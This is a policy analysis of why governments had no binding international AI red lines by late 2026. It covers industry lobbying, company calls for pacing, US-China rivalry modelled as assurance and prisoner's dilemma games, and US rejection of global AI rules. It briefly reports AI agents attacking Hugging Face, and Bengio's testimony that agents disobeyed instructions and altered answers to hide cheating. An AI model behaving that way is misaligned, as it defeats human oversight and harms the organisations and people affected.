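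Voluntary measures do not always displace law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which several had already been doing voluntarily. In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to help comply with the AI Act. These voluntary measures all dealt with how companies develop and test their models. The Seoul commitments came out of an international summit, but governments weren't negotiating a treaty, so they did not offer the commitments as a replacement for one.

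### When companies asked for limits

In 2026 many leaders of the AI industry asked for rules, although the account so far suggests an industry that resists them. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the main AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by early August.

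The letter asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and it named no red line. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

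Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counts 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind unit (about 2%).

The signatories wanted government help because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. An agreement between competitors might also break antitrust law.

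On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress and set out three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

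Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Others in the industry opposed a slowdown.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

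On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. These limits would be a broad red line if states adopted them. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large developers could afford audits and evaluators, but companies with many small custom models could not. The concern is reasonable, but a law could exempt models trained below a compute threshold. A cap on training would restrict the largest developers most, so it would be a poor way for them to suppress smaller competitors.

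Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed slowing the AI race when Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf also questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

### Statements and spending

A company's political spending can support different policies from its public statements. Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence after giving millions to a network that campaigns for light regulation. The two positions are compatible if he wants national or international rules and objects only to differing state laws, but his money did not fund a campaign for international rules.

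Anthropic's spending fits its statements better. The company supported the AI laws in California and New York, and by June 2026 Amodei wanted binding federal rules modelled on those for aircraft. But it also lobbied for export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors, and it proposed requiring companies to admit outside evaluators, which it already did voluntarily. Neither company is known to have spent much promoting a treaty.

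Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", given Public First's $15 million for Bores. Lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until January 2027, so there is no record yet of whether the companies' lobbyists changed their tone as their leaders did.

### Treaties and hostile industries

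States have made treaties against the wishes of powerful industries. Tobacco companies worked for years to undermine the World Health Organization's efforts against smoking, but the organization's member states adopted a convention on tobacco control in 2003, and more than 180 parties have joined. Oil, coal and car companies campaigned against the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, but it entered into force in 2005. The United States signed both agreements but has not ratified either.

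These examples suggest that a hostile industry may help keep one country out of a treaty but cannot easily stop all the others from joining. But a cap on AI training would achieve much less without the United States.

An industry can also help bring about a treaty. American chemical manufacturers advised on the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to approve it, which it did in 1997. They had little to lose from a ban on poison gas and wanted to keep trading with the countries that joined. AI companies are in a similar position on several narrow red lines. OpenAI and Anthropic already forbid customers from using their models to make biological weapons or sexual images of children.

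### Whether the United States would have agreed without the lobbying

Lobbying may be one reason countries did not agree to cap AI training, but it does not explain why they did not ban letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since no company is known to have opposed such a ban.

Even there, the American government had reasons to refuse that did not depend on what companies wanted. It objected to global governance of AI on principle and because of its rivalry with China. It was also willing to overrule AI companies, but by its own decision and not under a treaty. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own.

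The companies' change of position in September is a rough test of whether their opposition had been the main obstacle. If it had, American policy should have softened once they asked for limits, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks later. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

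The test is far from conclusive. Eleven weeks is a short time to change a law, and the proposals of 30 November were only days old by early December. Earlier lobbying could also have had lasting effects, since advisers stay in office and politicians remember who paid for their campaigns. Still, the United States would probably have refused a broad red line even if AI companies had never lobbied.

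The industry's political spending may also have hurt the chances of a treaty indirectly, by weakening AI companies' own reasons to want one. An AI company facing a tough American law would have a reason to want a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors, as American makers of CFCs did. Leading the Future spent its money trying to prevent tough state laws. California and New York passed AI safety laws anyway, but these mainly require companies to disclose how they manage risks, which costs too little to make a company want the same rule imposed on its foreign competitors.

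## Rivalry between the United States and China

The fear of losing to China would exist even without lobbyists. The United States and China have the world's strongest AI industries, and they could one day fight a war over Taiwan. A limit on frontier AI would achieve little unless both accepted it, and each might expect the other to cheat. According to this explanation, their rivalry is why they had not agreed to binding red lines by the end of 2026.

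### The race argument

The argument for refusing a limit has six steps:

1. Advanced AI will bring great economic and military power.
2. Most of that power will go to the country that develops it first, and a lead may become permanent.
3. A limit slows down any country that obeys it.
4. Neither country can be sure that the other is obeying.
5. A country that obeys alone could therefore fall behind for good.
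6. Each government should refuse the limit, even if it would prefer a world in which both obeyed.

The conclusion depends heavily on whether a lead can become permanent. Leads in AI have been short so far, and Finke estimated the American lead at about seven months. People who expect AI to automate AI research reply that even a short lead could widen quickly once that happens. If they are wrong, a country that fell behind could catch up, and it would lose much less by trusting a rival that cheated.

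The argument also treats all limits alike, although a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would slow nobody's research.

### A game with two players

A simple game shows when the race argument holds. Two governments each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one government, and the other faces the same choice.

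| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains.

- Restraining is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average.
- Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* on average.
- Restraint pays if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must exceed two thirds.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so neither would cheat if it were sure the other would show restraint. But a government that thinks the other is only 60% likely to show restraint should race, because its expected payoff is 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore end up racing.

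If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, because the winner expects to dominate the loser, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*. Restraint would be the better choice only if *p* exceeded 2, which is impossible for a probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

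In the assurance game, the governments need only convince each other that they will show restraint, but in the prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty for cheating. Suppose inspectors had an even chance of catching a country that raced alone, and the other country could then impose a penalty of 4. The average payoff for racing alone would fall from 5 to 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. Early detection also helps in the assurance game. If it gave the honest country time to catch up, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* exceeded one half.

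Whether a government faces a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how likely and how bad it thinks an AI disaster would be. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 4 and racing alone at 5, unless it loses control of what it builds. If it values losing control at 0, a 20% chance of that cancels the advantage of racing alone over mutual restraint. If it values losing control at −20, a 4% chance is enough. That is close to the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so a government that took their answers seriously might not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

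A country loses very little if it alone refuses to let AI launch nuclear weapons. If restraining alone is worth 3 instead of the 0 in the original table, restraint is worth 3 + *p* and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

### Which game each government believes it is playing

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. American officials often use it. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research organisation. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said beating China is the main thing that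 matters. Officials who believe this think that racing alone is worth at least 5.

This belief has affected at least one stated decision. When Trump agreed to an alert system for AI incidents in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

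Chinese leaders describe the situation differently. Xi Jinping told Trump that month that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Xi was describing an assurance game. But a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leading country to relax, so the statement is only weak evidence of what Xi believes.

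Analysts disagree about China's aims. On the Brookings podcast, Kyle Chan said American developers are nearly obsessed with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can), while Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public services. If that is right, reaching superintelligence first is worth less to China than many Americans assume. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, agreed on the same podcast that China concentrates on applications, but he thought the idea of a race was more deeply rooted in Chinese politics than in American politics, where it is often used to justify policies after the fact.

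Describing AI as a race can change each government's best choice without changing what either government wants. A Chinese official who hears that America must win will see less chance of American restraint, and an American official who hears the same from China will see less chance of Chinese restraint. In the assurance game, a drop in that chance from 70% to 60% is enough to make racing the better choice. If officials also believe that the winner takes everything, they may conclude that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance is useless.

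Some Chinese scholars make a similar argument. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue* collects several of their views. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that the race narrative weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that both sides become less secure as each seeks safety through a technological lead.

It is hard to tell how much the framing of AI as a race with China has shaped policy. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, said the Trump administration often uses this framing to explain its push for energy production and its limits on AI regulation. If Edelman is right that the framing is mostly a justification, the administration might have wanted the same policies without a Chinese rival.

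### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China talked about AI several times between 2024 and 2026. The table shows what each step produced.

| Step | Result | Written? | Binding? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None announced | No joint text | No | Nothing to check |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in each government's account | No | No |
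| Action plans, July 2025 | Two separate national plans | Yes | No | Nothing agreed to check |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | In officials' announcements | No | Only whether they meet |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, in separate statements | No | Not what each side leaves out |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account | No published text | No | No |

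The Geneva talks went badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

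Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought the policy was sensible for itself, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The game predicts this outcome when a government loses almost nothing by restraining itself alone.

The two governments then stopped formal talks on AI risk for about two years, and their plans from July 2025 differed widely. The American AI Action Plan was titled *Winning the Race*. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days later, called for cooperation through the UN and shared safety standards. Neither plan proposed a treaty with prohibitions.

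An American model helped to restart the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to protect their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. China's government had reason to worry about a tool it could not examine, and the American government had reason to worry that criminals or terrorists would soon have something similar.

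Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. China's official account of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), does not mention AI, but on 19 May a ministry spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

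The White House announced that Xi's state visit to Washington in September had produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both and gave November as the date of the next round. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

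### Whether China confirmed the Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

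China does not appear to have confirmed it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Trump said only that they had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

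Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, or Chinese officials may have agreed only to the general principle of human control and left him to interpret it. Without a shared text, other governments cannot tell which happened, and China could later deny the military point without contradicting anything it has published.

Bessent's wording is also loose. At one point in the interview he applied the understanding to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another only to major operations. Rubber-stamping an AI's decision would also count as human involvement. The 2024 statement covered a much narrower subject but was firmer, because it required human control of the decision itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

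The same day, Trump and Xi could easily have put part of it in writing. They issued a joint declaration with President Vladimir Putin of Russia, affirming that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The three leaders could have added a sentence on human control of nuclear launch without giving up anything they are known to want.

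Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expected them to decide there on tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce. A text on AI signed at the summit would have narrowly met the Global Call's deadline, but neither government had announced one by early December.

### Chip controls

The two governments kept trying to hold each other back while they talked about safety. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, relaxing and tightening the rules as relations changed. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes a period when the United States let China buy more chips, including Nvidia's H200, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026. Soon after the Beijing summit, the US-based Council on Foreign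 Relations cited a report that Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten major companies.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while they built up their own supply.

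Chan thinks the controls are slowing Chinese developers in the short term by limiting the computing power they have for training large models. In the longer term, the controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. They could therefore help the United States keep its lead now but make a later agreement harder to enforce, since inspectors would have to track chips from two separate supply chains.

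Export controls also weaken the American reason for wanting a treaty. A treaty would slow both countries, whereas the controls slow only China.

They make a cap on training less attractive to China. In the original game, both countries value mutual restraint equally, but a cap could leave China permanently in second place. If China therefore valued mutual restraint at 3 instead of 4, racing would be at least as good for it as restraint, however likely the United States was to keep the agreement. A cap that let the weaker country catch up first would solve this problem, but the United States would have little reason to sign it.

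In theory, the United States could offer chips in exchange for limits on Chinese AI. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against this and want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, also wants the two kept separate, but he favours a tougher policy on both. Separating them protects the safety talks from trade disputes, but it also removes the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for a binding limit.

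### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. In November the Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several.

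The dispute over distillation makes trust harder, because many American officials see distillation as theft and expect a country that steals to cheat on a treaty. But distillation also weakens the argument for racing. If a rival can quickly copy much of a leading model's ability, a lead brings less lasting power, and the payoff from racing alone is less than 5. Distillation would matter less if the leading country kept its best models private. This gives the United States another reason for secrecy and makes inspections harder to accept.

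### What China wants, and what it has refused

China says it wants international rules for AI. In July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also wants a central role for the UN and a larger voice for developing countries, and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It already has binding domestic rules on AI services, so it does not object to regulation in general.

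China has been much more cautious about international prohibitions. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. When the General Assembly first voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons, in December 2023, China abstained. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan on military AI in Seoul that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, although Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden two months later.

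These decisions suggest that China prefers broad principles, narrow definitions and texts it has helped write, but they do not show that it would refuse every binding red line. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted the convention's inspectors ever since. Nobody is known to have offered China a binding ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

China has also refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reducing nuclear arms, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It could make the same argument about AI as long as it has fewer advanced chips than the United States.

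Cai, a Chinese expert, wrote that Beijing would also reject risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. McGuire, by contrast, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI. Any treaty between the two countries would have to reconcile these positions.

Open models could be another obstacle. Chinese developers publish the weights of nearly all their models so that companies around the world will build on them. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Xi regularly calls for human control of AI, but a strict rule that operators must always be able to shut a system down would heavily burden these developers.

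### Arms control during the Cold War

The strongest objection to this explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other and still signed arms control treaties. They signed despite their mutual distrust because they feared nuclear war and because each could see roughly what the other was doing.

The timing also made an agreement harder. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have left it without a bomb while the Americans kept theirs until the controls were working. It tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. In AI, China may be closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1946 than in 1972, though its models are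 only months behind American ones.

Rivals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate mainly because they fear later retaliation. Suppose two governments play every year, and each promises to race forever if the other cheats once. If a cheat gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of another year of play stays above one third. During the Cold War, Soviet and American leaders could expect many more rounds, because a few hidden missiles would not have decided a nuclear war. Someone who frames AI as a race, in which the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently, expects no later rounds and so has no retaliation to fear.

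Shared wording sometimes comes before a treaty. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the Shenzhen declaration's line about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, but negotiators had been working on those missiles for years, and Gorbachev was willing to accept inspections. By November 2026 the United States and China had a few shared sentences on AI but no negotiators working on a treaty.

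### Modest talks or a pact without trust

Many analysts who want the two countries to cooperate do not want them to negotiate a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a regular exchange between technical experts, in which each side explains how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what it does to make the models safer. Neither side would have to give anything up. They say the talks should not aim at a binding treaty, and they would consider red lines only after the two sides had slowly built some trust.

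Xiao also calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends narrow technical cooperation. Her colleague Sun Chenghao is more ambitious and would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, take it to the UN, and work out more detailed controls between China and the United States. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries need to agree on red lines within those systems. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, also thinks the dialogue could define red lines, including on cyberattacks, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation.

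Modest talks are easier to start and less likely to collapse, but they offer no protection if a government changes its mind. Even a perfectly successful exchange of testing methods would not have produced a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Wagman thinks the two governments can go further without trusting each other. They are unlikely to agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI, but neither benefits if AI escapes control or helps someone cause a biological disaster. Wagman would leave the general speed of AI development out of the negotiations. In game-theory terms, a pause that depends on agreed warning signs makes restraint temporary and therefore a smaller sacrifice, and the risk of detection makes racing alone less attractive.

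This is a sound answer to the claim that trust must come first, since Cold War treaties worked in much the same way. It is less convincing about how strong the temptation is. A government that expects permanent dominance from winning might accept almost any penalty, and warning signs would have to appear early enough for its rival to respond. Edelman makes a more limited claim, based on seven years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. These talks continued without mutual trust because both sides had an interest in them. They show that distrust need not prevent discussion, but experts in such talks do not have to give up any military advantage.

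### Which red lines the rivalry blocked

Rivalry is a good explanation for why there was no cap on training or ban on superintelligence. Countries would gain the most from cheating on such limits, and in 2026 neither country could reliably verify the other's compliance. The limits would also have preserved an American lead that China wanted to close.

The rivalry does much less to explain the lack of a binding agreement on narrow red lines. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons did not require either country to trust the other. The two countries also cooperate against some crimes while competing in technology. In Shenzhen, Xi praised their joint work against drug trafficking and online fraud. They could presumably have worked together in the same way against AI-generated sexual images of children.

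The agreements of 2026 also show that the United States and China could negotiate when they wanted something. They wanted warning of accidents and protection from criminals and terrorists, and by September they had a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government is known to have asked the other for any binding prohibition.

Ending the rivalry would not have removed every obstacle to a broad agreement. Trump said on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reported. That objection would apply even to a rule that China was certain to obey.

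## US opposition to global rules

The American government objected to international rules on AI in general, even rules that China might follow. Most leading developers are American, so a limit on frontier AI would achieve much less without the United States. The United States can also veto any resolution of the UN Security Council and, like any participating state, block decisions in forums that require consensus. According to this explanation, states had no binding red lines by the end of 2026 because the country whose participation mattered most refused to consider them.

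### Refusals and votes since 2025

The first refusal came at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about three weeks after President Donald Trump returned to office. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Nawar reports in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that both governments thought the text lacked clarity and neglected national security. Vice President JD Vance gave broader reasons in a speech at the summit, warning that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that authoritarian governments wanted to use AI for censorship.

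A year later the United States and 85 other countries, including China, endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit. Nawar concludes that the United States accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything that could lead to binding rules. That fits most of what followed, but the Paris statement it declined to sign was also voluntary. The administration may simply have disliked that statement's emphasis on inclusion and sustainability, which it was also attacking at home.

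At the UN, the United States let the August 2025 resolution on a scientific panel and a global dialogue pass without a vote. But in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, and an American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. The Assembly could therefore act despite American opposition, and a majority could have opened treaty negotiations in the same way.

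In late 2025, the United States voted against two UN General Assembly resolutions that concerned narrow red lines more directly. One was the annual resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had supported in 2023 and 2024. The other addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Neither resolution was binding, and a government can reject a resolution while agreeing that humans should control nuclear weapons. But these votes make it harder to argue that the United States objected only to broad limits.

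The United States made its broadest refusal on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

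### Trump's speech to the General Assembly

Trump repeated the refusal in person on 22 September 2026, telling the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". Days earlier, more than 20 countries had asked for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China had signed that appeal, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

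Trump compared people who warn about AI with people who had warned about global warming. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). He did acknowledge that the technology brings challenges. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes his promise to "encourage it, not rein it in", but adds that he also promised to watch it closely and to keep the American lead safely and responsibly.

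He also announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found that news outlets' transcriptions of the speech differed in places, but several agreed on the new name. The name could complicate negotiations, because a government that uses it for all AI could hardly sign a ban on superintelligence without first agreeing on another term for the systems the ban was meant to cover.

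### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council met on frontier AI the next day. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it makes the knowledge needed for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, spoke first. He told ambassadors that AI agents built by leading companies had disobeyed instructions and changed their answers to hide cheating. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio said some of the agents' actions would be crimes if a person had committed them. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, and companies that wanted to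 slow down could do so.

Three chief executives followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should build a system only if they had strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards and a fast way to report incidents. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

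Of the speakers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to asking for an international red line. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for dangerous models.

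Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, was more worried about unequal access to powerful AI than about its power. He asked companies to share full records of what their agents do, and warned against science-fiction imagery. He said his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones were more restricted.

Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that AI was safe and that companies were transparent. Liberia's ambassador, quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), said the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, but warned against regulating too much or too little.

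Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that fast progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. He also said the United States was committed to diplomacy and dialogue, according to *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. But he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation.

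China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied by defending the UN. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) gives the fullest account. Fu said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, developing countries should have a larger voice, and states should soon agree on a global framework with broad support. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

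Much of the speech criticized American policy, though Fu did not name the United States. He objected to exclusive technology blocs that force other states to take sides, and defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers. The News International reports that he also accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". On military AI, he asked states to avoid an arms race and ensure that humans always make the final decision. He invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had already established in Shanghai.

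The American and Chinese positions, which commentators described as opposites, were opposed on the UN's role but differed less over red lines. Fu asked for a framework without proposing a treaty or listing prohibitions, apart from the general principle of human control over military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he made much the same case to the Council on 24 November, opposing "overstretching the concept of national security" and again asking for support for the UN as the main channel. If the United States had agreed to everything Fu requested in September, states would have had a UN process on AI but still no binding red line.

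Russia's deputy ambassador took a position closer to the American one. He agreed that humans must keep control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls and any dialogue should proceed by consensus. So even without US opposition, at least one veto-holding member of the Council would still have had doubts about international rules.

The UN Security Council can bind every member state without a treaty, and the United States has used this power when it wanted to. In 2004, at President George W. Bush's urging, the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could have required states to prohibit anyone from using AI to make biological weapons, which was close to what Amodei proposed. The resolution would have needed nine votes and no veto.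 No government is known to have drafted such a resolution.

### The administration's reasons

American officials' most basic objection is about sovereignty. Voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, but not the head of an international regulator. On this view, a democracy should write its own rules and cooperate with others when it chooses. After Amodei's September essay, Trump also said that his government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, so he saw little need for an outside body. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, made a related argument to the General Assembly, saying that state control of AI would give governments "the power to limit what others may create" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

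The second worry, which Vance raised in Paris, is that authoritarian governments would use international rules to censor. China's AI rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". If a UN body set standards for what AI systems may tell people, China would help write them. The UN Cybercrime Convention gives some basis for this worry. Russia proposed it, and human rights groups warned that governments could use its surveillance powers against their critics.

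Officials also think that American leadership is good for the United States and its allies. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", Trump told the Assembly. A country that builds the best models can sell them, use them for defence and set technical standards that others follow. The leading country would lose more from an international limit than the others would, and rivals might support one for that reason.

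These objections are serious when applied to a global regulator with power over AI models, but much weaker against a short ban that each state enforces itself. For example, a rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons gives no one a means of censorship. The United States has also accepted considerable outside authority when it wanted a ban badly enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lets international inspectors into its chemical plants.

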